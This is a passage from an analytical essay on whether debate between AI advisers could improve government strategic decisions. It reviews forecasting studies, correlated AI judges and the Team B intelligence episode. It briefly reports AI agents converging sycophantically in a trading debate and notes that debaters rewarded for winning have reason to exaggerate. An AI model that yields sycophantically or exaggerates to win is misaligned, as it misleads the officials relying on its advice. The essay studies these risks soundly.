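Calibration means that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, so a full check has to wait for outcomes such as ratification. Before then, officials can check whether the probabilities are consistent. If one copy gives ratification a 75% chance and another gives failure to ratify a 60% chance, at least one is wrong. Consistent answers can still be inaccurate, since 60% and 40% would pass and so would 90% and 10%. Consistency is the only part of calibration that anyone can ever check for the claim that the rival would have raced, because no outcome will show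 whether that claim is true.

Agreement among judges is weaker evidence than it looks if they make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges, where 0 would mean no relationship. A standard formula converts n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ into an equivalent number of independent judges:

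n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ).

Ten judges with a correlation of 0.21 provide about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.39 for another panel, whose nine judges are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 test items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

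Officials could estimate ρ, like b, for claims about inspections but not for claims about what the rival would have done. A unanimous jury would add little certainty about what the rival would have done, though a divided one would at least show the minister that the debate had not settled the question.

Concessions seem more promising, because a debater who wants to win has a reason not to make them. If the debater opposing the treaty admits that electricity meters would register a run ten times over the limit, the minister has some reason to believe it. However, willingness to concede varies greatly with the model and the format. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) asked pairs of models to assign blame in 1,000 everyday disputes that had divided readers of an online forum. When the models answered simultaneously, GPT-4.1 changed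 its first verdict in 3.1% of disputes against Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.6% against Gemini 2.0 Flash. Against GPT-4.1, Claude changed its first verdict in 28.2% of disputes and Gemini in 41.2%.

GPT-4.1 was far more compliant when the models took turns. When Claude spoke first, the pair agreed in the first round nearly 90% of the time, compared with about 40% when GPT-4.1 spoke first. A count of concessions in the treaty debate could therefore depend as much on the choice of model and the speaking order as on the strength of the arguments. Concessions about what the rival would have done are even weaker evidence, because a debater can honestly concede a false claim that both sides believe.

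## Forecasting studies, where the answer arrives after the debate

Forecasting questions, such as whether a rival will ratify a treaty within a year, are the closest testable substitute for strategic questions. Researchers don't know the answer during the debate, but they can check the verdict against it later.

Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recalls that in the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed how fundamentally eminent analysts disagreed about the course of the cold war. No one could tell from their arguments which of them deserved to be called experts. Tetlock later collected experts' predictions and compared them with what happened. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) proposes a similar approach for AI, using forecasting as practice for strategic analysis, although skill on questions that can be checked may not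 carry over to those that can't.

### Models that read one another's forecasts

Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, tested whether exchanging reasons makes AI forecasts more accurate. They used 202 resolved yes-or-no questions from a tournament on the forecasting platform Metaculus, on subjects such as geopolitics and economics. Each of three models gave a probability with its reasons, read what the other two had written, and then gave a new probability. The group's forecast was the median of the three.

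Some groups combined GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and others were three copies of one model. Group members either all read the same background notes or each read different ones. The table gives the average log loss, a penalty for putting a low probability on what actually happened. Lower is better, and always answering 50% would give 0.693.

| Group | Background notes | Before exchange | After exchange | p-value |
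|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | Same for all | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| Different models | Different for each | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
| Copies of one model | Same for all | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |
| Copies of one model | Different for each | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |

With different models and the same notes, the exchange reduced log loss by about 4%, which is like raising the probability a group typically gave to the actual outcome from 60.6% to 61.8%. This was the only statistically significant result among the four tests, and Schneider and Schramm did not correct for multiple testing. A common correction would require a p-value below 0.0125. This result does not meet that threshold.

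Copies of one model did slightly worse after the exchange, though chance could explain the drop. Schneider and Schramm suggest that copies share the same errors, so a copy's forecast gives no independent view. The notes didn't measurably improve the models' first forecasts, so the experiment could not show whether models benefit from pooling their information.

### Why identical agents may gain nothing

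A theorem by Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) gives another reason to expect little from debate among copies. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes it as showing that discussion among agents with identical inputs does not change their expected accuracy from one round to the next. The theorem assumes a particular model of how agents revise their beliefs.

A simplified version shows why. Suppose an agent's belief consists of ten votes, six for the right answer and four for the wrong one. The agent hears an answer from a copy with the same belief, which names the right answer 60% of the time, and adds it as an eleventh vote. Its belief in the right answer becomes 7/11 or 6/11, and the average is

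0.6 × 7/11 + 0.4 × 6/11 = 0.6.

The agents may come to agree, but on average they get no closer to the truth. However, in this model a peer's answer counts as a vote, regardless of the reasoning behind it. An agent that changes its mind because it recognises a sound argument could do better, and AI debate depends on judges who do this.

In a July 2026 study, Li and colleagues tried to help copies of the same model by giving them different documents. They used 250 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket, each with up to 20 documents. They gave three copies of GPT-5.4-mini the more relevant half of the documents and divided the rest among them. The copies then exchanged arguments and the documents they had cited, but not their probabilities, and forecast again.

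Dividing the evidence among the three copies produced a Brier score of 0.165, compared with 0.182 when all three read everything and also saw one another's probabilities. On 231 questions from another set, the scores were 0.221 and 0.243. When the copies had identical evidence, their disagreement fell by about three quarters after one round, and their errors became almost perfectly correlated. A final adjustment for overconfidence lowered the scores for divided evidence to 0.158 and 0.201.

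The discussion seems to have contributed little. On the Polymarket questions, the average of the copies' forecasts before any exchange already scored 0.170. Keeping each copy's probability private may have mattered more. When all three copies read everything but shared only arguments and citations, they scored 0.165, the same as with divided evidence. On the other set of questions, dividing the evidence still gave a clear advantage. A government consulting several AI systems could easily take the same precaution by hiding each system's probability from the others.

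Only 23.2% of the Polymarket questions resolved "yes", so someone who knew that rate and gave it as the answer to every question would have scored 0.178. None of the nine methods that Li and colleagues compared with their own had a better score.

### The missing experiment

The models in these studies cooperate. Nobody assigns them opposing sides or rewards them for winning, and no judge decides between them. No published experiment appears to have tested judged, adversarial debate on forecasts.

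The nearest study is *Multi-Agent Debate for Explainable Trading* (2026), in which AI agents with different roles propose investments in a simulated market, criticise one another and revise their proposals, and another model acts as judge. Under severe market stress, the agents converged on dividing the money equally, whichever models played the roles. The paper attributes this to sycophancy, meaning the agents gave way to one another too readily. Debaters rewarded only for winning have no such reason to converge, but they do have a reason to exaggerate. A government therefore cannot learn much about debate from either the small benefits of cooperation or its faults.

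The no-gain theorem doesn't settle the question either, because it concerns only the agents' own beliefs. A minister who has read none of the documents could learn from the debaters even if they learn nothing from each other.

Researchers could run the missing experiment with existing tools. Two copies of a model would argue for "yes" and "no" on several hundred open questions, judges would give a probability before and after each debate, and the researchers would wait for the outcomes. Some of the data needed is already public. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) presents forecasts of political events by experts, Metaculus users and three AI systems, together with the AI systems' reasons.

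A study would also have to compare the judges' forecasts with the AI's own probability. If a minister hears a debate and then forecasts less accurately than the debaters' underlying model, the minister would have done better to ask the model for its probability.

### AI and human forecasters

That number is now hard to beat, because the best AI forecasting systems are about as accurate as the best human forecasters. In Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, a team of ten professional forecasters finished 0.26 points per question ahead of a team of the ten best AI systems, a gap that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still beat every AI system.

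In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result. Several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, who are people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. But the institute had last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and relied on a statistical adjustment to compare them with newer systems. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to using these old predictions as the baseline. Good Judgment has a financial interest, since it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is fair. It doesn't apply to Wilson's comparison, in which people and AI systems forecast the same questions in the same season.

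Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters receive the market's current price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August had reliably beaten that price. A system could therefore score well by staying close to what a crowd already believes. Many of the questions a government faces, such as what a rival's leader privately intends, have no market price.

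Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* quotes a prediction by the researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because chance limits how accurate either can be. If they are right, debate can't raise accuracy much further on those events, even with better arguments.

### Forecasting a war as it happened

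A forecaster can do well on average in a tournament but poorly on the kind of question a government cares about most. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) tested AI models on the early stages of the 2026 war between Iran and the United States and Israel, which began after the models' training data ended. The researchers chose 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March and gave the models only news published before each one. Across those moments they asked 42 questions with checkable answers, such as whether Britain would become directly involved.

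On 27 February, the day before the first strikes, the models generally described open conflict as close. The researchers then asked separately whether Washington might put sanctions or diplomacy ahead of military action. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash gave considerable weight to reports of progress in the Geneva talks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave diplomacy a much lower probability, arguing that the scale of the military build-up had created its own momentum. In a debate, an opponent could have pointed out that a model's two answers were hard to reconcile.

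In a similar case, Gemini gave a much higher probability of British involvement after reading opposition politicians' demands to join the strikes, while the other two models gave more weight to the absence of British warships in the Gulf. The researchers judged the models more reliable on economics and logistics than on politics with many actors. Ratification is a political question of this kind, and the debate about it would depend on similar signals from leaders and their opponents.

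The study is better evidence of how models reason than of how accurate they are. Its 42 questions concern one war, so their outcomes are closely connected. The researchers also waited at least a week for each event and counted it as not having occurred if it hadn't happened by then, even though it might still happen later.

### When the answer leaks

Waiting for events is slow, so researchers often run backtests, which ask about past events while trying to keep the outcome from the forecaster. The outcome can still leak. For example, a model may have read about the event in training, or a search engine may return a page with the wrong date. Asking the model to ignore what it knows doesn't solve the problem. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's analyses and other research, cites a test in which the Brier scores of models told to pretend ignorance differed by 52% from scores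 under genuine ignorance. The review gives reliance on backtests as one reason to distrust earlier claims of superforecaster-level accuracy.

Even a small leak can change scores by more than the effects researchers are looking for. Suppose a group's log loss would be 0.501 without a leak. If its members know the answers to 5% of the questions and make almost no error on them, while their loss on the other 95% stays at 0.501, the average falls to about 0.476. That improvement is larger than the one Schneider and Schramm found from exchanging reasons.

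Leakage could also look like a benefit of discussion. If one of three different models had seen some outcomes in training, it could pass them to the others, whereas three copies of one model would all have seen the same outcomes. Discussion would then seem to help different models but not copies, which is the pattern in the table. Schneider and Schramm say that all three models' training data ended before the questions appeared, which rules out this explanation if the stated dates are right.

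A model can have an advantage in a backtest without knowing any outcomes. FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasting systems, found no sign of foreknowledge in a sample of Claude Opus 5's searches on the company's benchmark, but could not rule out that the model searched more effectively because its training data ended closer to the events. In a backtest of debate, the judges might also remember what happened, and using a model with an earlier training cutoff can address this only for AI judges.

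### Questions that resolve too late

Some forecasts resolve too late to guide anyone. Between June and October 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast long-term risks from AI, nuclear war, climate change and pandemics in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They could earn rewards for accuracy and for persuasive arguments. The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The gap between the two groups narrowed little over months of discussion.

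The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 shorter-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The groups were about equally accurate overall, so their record does not yet show which group to trust.

The institute then arranged a closer exchange between 22 people who disagreed about AI, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). The concerned group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12%. Neither group moved substantially towards the other. The participants also looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. They expected the answer to one of the best questions to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only about one.

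This result casts some doubt on the idea that good arguments bring informed people closer to agreement. But each participant argued for one side while judging the other side's case, and had probably thought about the subject for years. A minister who begins undecided might respond differently, though one who has distrusted the rival throughout a long career may respond more like the participants.

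The search for decisive questions could still help a government. Before the treaty debate, each side could name an event that would change its forecast if it happened in the next six months, such as the rival cancelling a large chip order. Later events would then count for or against a written position, even if the main disagreement remained.

Researchers could also test long-range forecasting on past events. Forethought suggests training capable models only on old data, so that researchers could ask about events decades after the data ended and check the answers at once. Any later material in the training data would cause the same leakage problem as in other backtests.

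### Scoring forecasters against one another

Reciprocal scoring, which Karger, Monrad, Mellers and Tetlock proposed in 2021, rewards forecasters for predicting the forecasts of another skilled group, so it doesn't require a known outcome. If the groups can't coordinate and each expects the other to look for the truth, honest research is a good way to predict what the other will conclude. On questions with known outcomes, people rewarded this way forecasted about as accurately as people rewarded for predicting the outcomes. The 2022 tournament used the method for its long-range questions.

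Forecasters score higher by predicting the other group's forecasts than by reporting their own beliefs, which is the same weakness that appeared when a judge's opinion replaced the outcome in a proper scoring rule. If both groups have read the same histories of arms races, they may reward each other for sharing a mistake.

Agreement between AI systems has the same weakness. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking two AI systems about the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. FutureSearch's system gave it a 1% chance and Preseen's gave it 2.2%. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, whose allies are working for such a treaty, was not persuaded, and thought the question too different from those the systems had been shown to forecast well. He may be right, but his dislike of the answer may have influenced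 his judgement, and the systems' records on ordinary questions can't settle whether he is.

### How many decisions a test would need

Suppose a government wants to compare debate with its usual briefings. It suspects that ministers reach the right verdict 60% of the time with briefings and 70% of the time with debate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, it needs the following number of resolved cases for each method:

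n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.65 × 0.35) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3)]² / 0.1² ≈ 356.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk, and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of success. The 0.65 is the average of the two accuracies. To distinguish 60% accuracy from 65%, the government would need about 1,470 cases for each method.

Forecasting tournaments can come close to such numbers. Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament had 297 scored questions in about 14 weeks. Testing AI forecasters requires so many questions that Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) built a system to write and resolve them automatically, which they describe in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*.

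Governments make far fewer comparable strategic decisions. Washington and Moscow signed only about ten major nuclear arms agreements between 1972 and 2010. A government that faced four similar treaty decisions a year would need 178 years to collect 356 cases for each method. It would need fewer cases if it applied both methods to every case, with different ministers using each. If exactly one method gave the right verdict in 30% of cases, about 230 cases would be enough, but collecting them would still take nearly 60 years. The AI systems and the rivals would have changed long before then.

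Asking for probabilities instead of right-or-wrong verdicts would provide more information from each case. The government could also enlarge the sample by counting trade deals, sanctions and troop movements as similar decisions, but success at predicting trade deals would be less informative about a treaty on AI. A more practical test would use hundreds of small forecasts that feed into strategic decisions, such as whether a legislature will hold a vote by June. It could show whether debate improves those forecasts, but not whether debate improves the decisions that depend on them.

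### What a good record leaves open

Many of the forecasts a minister needs depend on what the government does. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts who spoke to Alexander thought the systems were still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions.

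Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose relations with the rival are equally likely to be tense or calm. In tense times the government stays out of the treaty 80% of the time, and the rival races 90% of the time. In calm times the government stays out only 20% of the time, and the rival races 30% of the time. Suppose also that the treaty has no effect whatever on the rival. Then the chance that the rival races is

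- 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78% if the government stays out, and
- 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 42% if it joins.

Both forecasts are correct, and a forecaster who gave them would build an excellent record. But if a minister subtracted one from the other, he or she would wrongly conclude that the treaty, which has no effect, cuts the chance of a race by 36 points.

The error disappears if the forecaster compares joining and staying out at the same level of tension. Alexander suggests that AI systems could do this for many variables at once, since they can work through far more combinations than people can, but someone would still have to know which variables matter. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to test causal forecasts in Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what follows. These tests would show whether an AI system can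 tell cause from coincidence, though only in a simulated world, as with IARPA's simulations.

A forecasting record also covers only the kinds of events that were forecast. According to Alexander, the best human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress itself. In the summer of 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of mathematics' Millennium Prize problems that year, and it had done so by November. The treaty's benefits depend on how fast AI would advance without it, so a system with an excellent record on elections might still misjudge those benefits badly.

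Forecasts leave the value judgement to the minister. At most, a forecaster could predict what the minister will choose.

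## The record of organised opposition in government decisions

Governments had human advisers argue against one another over questions with no known answer long before anyone proposed AI debate. These cases were not controlled experiments, but at least one is old enough that archives have opened and historians can check which side was right.

### Multiple advocacy

Government departments disagree about foreign policy whether or not a president wants them to. George (1972), in *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy*, proposed that presidents turn these disagreements into a balanced debate. The president, or an official acting for the president, would find an advocate for every serious option and make up for differences in the advocates' resources, so that a department with more analysts or a more forceful leader could not win with a weak case. They would also watch for malfunctions,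 such as everyone agreeing too quickly, and correct them before they affected the decision. George recognised that such a debate takes time, which a crisis may not allow.

*The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* calls this a "mixed system" because a central manager runs the contest but the advocates come from different parts of the government or from outside it. In the treaty example, the defence ministry might have 200 analysts who expect the rival to cheat, while the foreign ministry has five who expect it to comply. The manager could lend the foreign ministry some staff, and could also ask someone to argue for an option that neither ministry had proposed.

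George's conditions describe a fair contest, but they don't guarantee that the winning argument is true.

The American Political Science Review published George's article in 1972 alongside a critical comment by Destler, of the Brookings Institution, and a rejoinder by George. Keeping the manager neutral later proved difficult in practice. Moens, a political scientist, tested the model on four episodes from Jimmy Carter's presidency, including the fall of the Shah of Iran. He concluded that Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, went from brokering the debate to arguing for a side. A manager with a preferred policy can decide who attends a meeting and which paper the president reads first. In an AI debate, whoever writes the debaters' instructions and selects their documents has similar power.

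### Team A and Team B

In the 1970s, American intelligence agencies produced a joint estimate of Soviet nuclear forces every year. Some of President Ford's outside advisers on intelligence thought, with reason, that the estimates were too reassuring. In 1964, the agencies had expected the Soviet Union to have between 400 and 700 intercontinental missiles by mid-1970, but it had 1,371. The advisers proposed that outsiders examine the same secret data to see whether it supported a different conclusion. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, resisted the idea in 1975, but his successor, George Bush, agreed to it in 1976.

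The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978) describes the exercise, which had three outside panels. According to Cahn's *How We Got Oversold on Overkill* (1993), they studied low-altitude air defences, the accuracy of Soviet missiles, and Soviet strategic objectives. "Team B" usually means the panel on objectives, led by Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia. "Team A" was the group of officials already writing that year's estimate, who disagreed among themselves about much of it.

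Team B's report, the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), states that the organisers deliberately picked experts "known to take a more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the agencies did. Pipes (1986), in *Team B*, recalls asking whether his panel should judge between competing views or argue for an alternative. Officials told him that if he disagreed with the official estimate, he should make as strong a case as he could. He took two members from the CIA's list of candidates and recommended nine other people.

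Team B therefore resembled a debater with an assigned side, except that its members already agreed with it. The officials had no similar instruction to defend the estimate as strongly as possible. They also sent fairly junior specialists to argue against well-known and articulate opponents, which the Senate committee called a needless mismatch. Multiple advocacy is supposed to correct this kind of inequality.

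After twelve weeks, Team B concluded that the agencies had misread Soviet motives by "mirror-imaging", or assuming that Soviet leaders thought like American ones. Americans generally regarded nuclear war as mutual suicide, so the agencies had assumed that Moscow wanted nuclear weapons mainly to deter an attack. Team B argued that Soviet leaders wanted to be able to fight and win a nuclear war. It saw no sign that civilian economic needs would limit Soviet military programmes, and thought the danger might peak between 1980 and 1983.

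The two technical panels had a productive exchange with the officials. The discussion of Soviet objectives involved much less give-and-take, and the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence thought the choice of members had predetermined its outcome. Debate theory would predict this difference, since people can narrow a dispute about missile accuracy to particular measurements, but a dispute about motives tends to end in rival interpretations of the same evidence. Pipes illustrated the difficulty with the example of a knife, which can do the same things whether a chef or the leader of a street gang buys it, although the purchase means something different in each case.

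### What later evidence showed

Raymond Garthoff, who had earlier worked on such estimates, reviewed Team B's claims in the CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*. He found that nearly all of Team B's criticisms of the 1976 estimate were wrong, and that its specific corrections always exaggerated the danger.

| Subject | Team B in 1976 | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Backfire bombers | Perhaps 500 built by early 1984 | 235 in 1984 |
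| SS-16 mobile long-range missile | The programme would continue apace | None deployed |
| Military spending | No limit imposed by civilian needs | Leaders had just cut back the rate of spending and did not raise it for nine years |
| Detecting submarines without sound | Some systems might already be in use | US government auditors saw no such technology in prospect in 1993 |

Team B's reasoning about submarines was also weak. It knew of heavy Soviet research but of no working system. It found this hard to understand, and suggested that the Soviet Union might already have deployed one that American intelligence had missed. Suppose an analyst starts with a 30% probability that such a system exists, and that intelligence would have a 40% chance of noticing it. Finding nothing should then reduce the probability to about 20%:

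0.3 × 0.6 / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7) ≈ 0.20.

Team B was on firmer ground when it said that the probability was not zero.

The question of missile accuracy, which one of the panels examined, took the longest to settle. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) uses Soviet documents to check the American estimates of accuracy, measured as the distance from the target within which half the warheads land. For the first Soviet missiles with several independently aimed warheads, the agencies originally estimated about 470 metres. The outside panel argued that the missiles were more accurate, and later official estimates generally used about 400 metres. The documents give 650 to 700 metres, so the original estimate was already too low and the official figure was even further off after the exercise.

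For the improved missiles that followed, the agencies estimated 220 to 280 metres, while Soviet planners' own figure was 350 to 400. That gap had large strategic consequences. In 1981, American intelligence thought that two Soviet warheads had a 75 to 80% chance of destroying an American missile silo. Suppose the figure was 78% and assumed an accuracy of 250 metres. In a simple model that ignores missile failures, changing the accuracy to 400 metres gives the silo a survival chance of

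0.22^((250/400)²) ≈ 0.55.

The chance of destroying the silo falls from 78% to about 45%. Many Americans at the time feared a "window of vulnerability" in which a surprise attack could destroy their land-based missiles. Podvig calculates that by 1991, the year the Soviet Union collapsed, Soviet forces had barely reached the capability attributed to them in the early 1980s.

### Who won and who was right

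No judge ever ruled on the exercise, so it is hard to say how persuasive Team B was. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, who was sympathetic to it, wrote in early 1978 that its view had gone "from heresy to respectability, if not orthodoxy" in about a year. Podvig says its conclusions influenced later official estimates of Soviet intentions. Garthoff thinks its direct effect was small, and attributes later changes in the figures to new evidence. Team B also had help outside the government, because details of its work leaked to the press and several members had leading roles in the Committee on the Present Danger, a campaign group that warned the public about Soviet power.

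The side that gained influence in Washington was therefore the less accurate one on most points that could be checked. The case shows that argument between well-informed experts with access to the same secret information can fail to favour the truth, at least when one side has more prestigious advocates and the other has not been instructed to rebut them. A single case can't show that this usually happens.

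A better-matched contest might still have reached a wrong answer, because both sides overestimated the accuracy of Soviet missiles. A judge who correctly sided with the officials would have accepted their estimated error of 470 metres, which was far too low. Garthoff remarks that the government needed a more imaginative "Team C", and neither side expected a weakening Soviet Union to seek disarmament within ten years.

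The Senate committee declined to say whose estimates were correct and examined only the procedure. Senator Malcolm Wallop objected that "the quality of an estimate depends, above all, upon its accuracy". He had a point, but nobody in 1978 could check a forecast of bomber numbers for 1984. Moynihan wanted to judge each side by how well it had predicted and explained recent events. The agencies did badly by that standard, because their estimates from 1963 to 1968 had forecast far fewer Soviet missiles than were later deployed. But a judge who relied on those estimates would have expected the agencies to understate the threat again, and their next errors were more often overstatements.

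Some questions took much longer to settle than others. The bomber forecast had a definite answer after eight years. The true accuracy of the missiles became public after about three decades, when researchers gained access to Soviet papers. Evidence about Soviet intentions also came after the cold war, when retired officers said their country had not sought the ability to strike first and win. Podvig thought their testimony needed support from documents, and found some in the records of what the missiles could do. The argument continues. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) reprinted parts of Team B's report with an introduction arguing that some of the faults Team B identified still affect American intelligence.

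Two further disputes may never end. Caspar Weinberger, who oversaw much of the American military build-up of the 1980s as defence secretary, told an interviewer in 1993 that "you should always use a worst-case analysis". Cahn, a former arms-control official, replied that the country had neglected its schools, health care and roads to pay for the build-up. They disagreed about how much protection is worth, a question that counting Soviet bombers can't settle. Weinberger added that the United States had won the cold war, but whether it would have done so with a smaller build-up is a counterfactual question.

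### Controlled studies of organised disagreement

Experiments can compare ways of arguing more fairly than history can, but someone has to define what counts as a good decision. Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) asked groups of business students to solve a company's strategic problem. Some groups used dialectical inquiry, in which one half proposes a plan and the other half builds a rival plan on opposing assumptions. Others used devil's advocacy, in which the second half only criticises the plan. The rest talked until they reached a consensus.

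Raters scored the groups' recommendations and the assumptions behind them. Both forms of organised conflict scored higher than consensus, and dialectical inquiry produced higher-rated assumptions than devil's advocacy. Members of the consensus groups were more satisfied and more willing to accept the decision. No company carried out the plans, so the scores measure only how good the reasoning looked to the raters. This limits what they can show about accuracy, because a debater who argues well can impress a rater just as they can impress a judge.

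Schwenk (1990) combined the results of experiments on devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry. Devil's advocacy did better than giving people one expert's recommendation, a comparison condition much like consultancy. Dialectical inquiry showed no reliable advantage over the single expert, and the two methods did not differ reliably from each other. Some of these experiments asked people to predict a number from a set of clues, so researchers could measure their errors. Those results are better evidence about accuracy, although the problems were much simpler than assessing a treaty.

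A critic's sincerity may matter too. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) compared groups that had a sincere dissenter with groups that had someone playing devil's advocate. The groups with a sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions, even when the devil's advocate was known to believe the assigned position. The study measured the number and quality of ideas, so a sincere dissenter might improve a group's thinking while being wrong about the question itself. *Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making*, a review of three decades of research, concludes that devil's advocacy gives some protection against conformity but is very difficult to put into practice.

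Intelligence agencies also teach the analysis of competing hypotheses, a method that requires no opponent. An analyst lists the possible explanations, checks each piece of evidence against all of them, and favours the one with the least evidence against it. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) tested the method on 50 intelligence analysts, about half of whom had just learned it. The analysts judged which of four invented tribes a person belonged to, using information about how common various traits were in each tribe. The correct probabilities could be calculated from this information, so nobody had to rate the analysts' reasoning.

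The analysts who used the method were slightly less accurate than those who did not. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) examined the analysts' written work and found that the trained group had skipped some steps, and that evidence on whether the method reduced confirmation bias was mixed. The researchers reduced the average error by 61% with a much simpler procedure, adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaging them across analysts. A government could do the same with its advisers' forecasts before it organises any debate.

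### Opposed AI advisers in governments

There is no well-known public case of a government setting two AI advisers against each other before a strategic decision. Officials use single AI assistants to search, summarise and draft, but nobody has the job of attacking the assistant's answer. Governments may have tried opposed advisers in secret, but outsiders have no results to judge them by.

The nearest public evidence comes from discussions of a single hypothetical AI assistant. *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024) describes an exercise in which technology and regional experts worked through an imagined Chinese blockade of Taiwan. When offered an assistant that could suggest military actions, the experts immediately wanted to know how it worked and why it made its recommendations. They also wanted to compare its advice with that of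 the human experts around the table. The assistant could therefore have slowed the decision.

The group thought an AI system might challenge leaders' assumptions, or might make groupthink worse if everyone deferred to it. One participant compared it to having Henry Kissinger at the table. A second, opposing system could make such deference harder, because officials can't defer to both.

Chivvis and Kavanagh also warn that a department could gain influence over the others by building its own AI adviser, and that the best-funded departments will probably build the most capable advisers. A debate between two AIs would not remove this advantage if the defence ministry built both.

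### What changes when the advocates are AI systems

AI systems would meet some of George's conditions more easily than people do. Team B complained that twelve weeks was too short to digest the material, whereas two AI systems could read it and exchange arguments within hours. Two copies of one model also have equal ability, so a government could avoid the mismatch between junior officials and famous opponents. But the minister would still need time to read and think, and AI debaters can produce far more text than Team B did. Unless someone limits the length of the debate, the minister may rely on a summary that neither side has checked.

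Copies of one model would be less likely to disagree in a useful way. Pipes gave great weight to Soviet writings about war and thought the agencies relied too much on satellites and other technical sources. Two copies would probably give more weight to the same kind of evidence. A government could partly correct for this by dividing the evidence, as Li and colleagues did with their forecasters. One copy could receive the rival's speeches and military writings and the other could receive data on its chip orders and electricity use, but their assumptions about how states behave would still come from the same training.

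An AI system has no career to protect, so it can contradict a general without risking a promotion and need not spend years defending a mistaken report. But concern for their reputation can keep human advisers from exaggerating, and an AI debater rewarded only for winning lacks that restraint. It is also told to object, which makes it more like a devil's advocate than a sincere dissenter. Nobody has tested whether officials would consider objections less carefully if they knew a machine had been told to raise them.

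A government can rerun an AI debate with the sides swapped, which may be the most useful difference from human opposition. It could not have asked Pipes to defend the official estimate with equal conviction to officials who had never heard him attack it. Suppose a government uses two different systems, P and Q, to debate joining the treaty, and shows each debate to new judges. Joining wins 80% of the debates when P argues for it and 50% when Q does. The 30-point gap comes from differences between the advocates. The average of 65% is a fairer measure of how strong the case for joining looks to these judges.

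Swapping sides can't remove a preference that the judges share, such as a general distrust of the rival, and it can't correct a mistaken fact that both systems accept. In 1976, swapped debates could have shown how much Team B owed to its more experienced advocates, but the debates would still have started from a figure of 470 metres for missiles whose real figure was at least 650.
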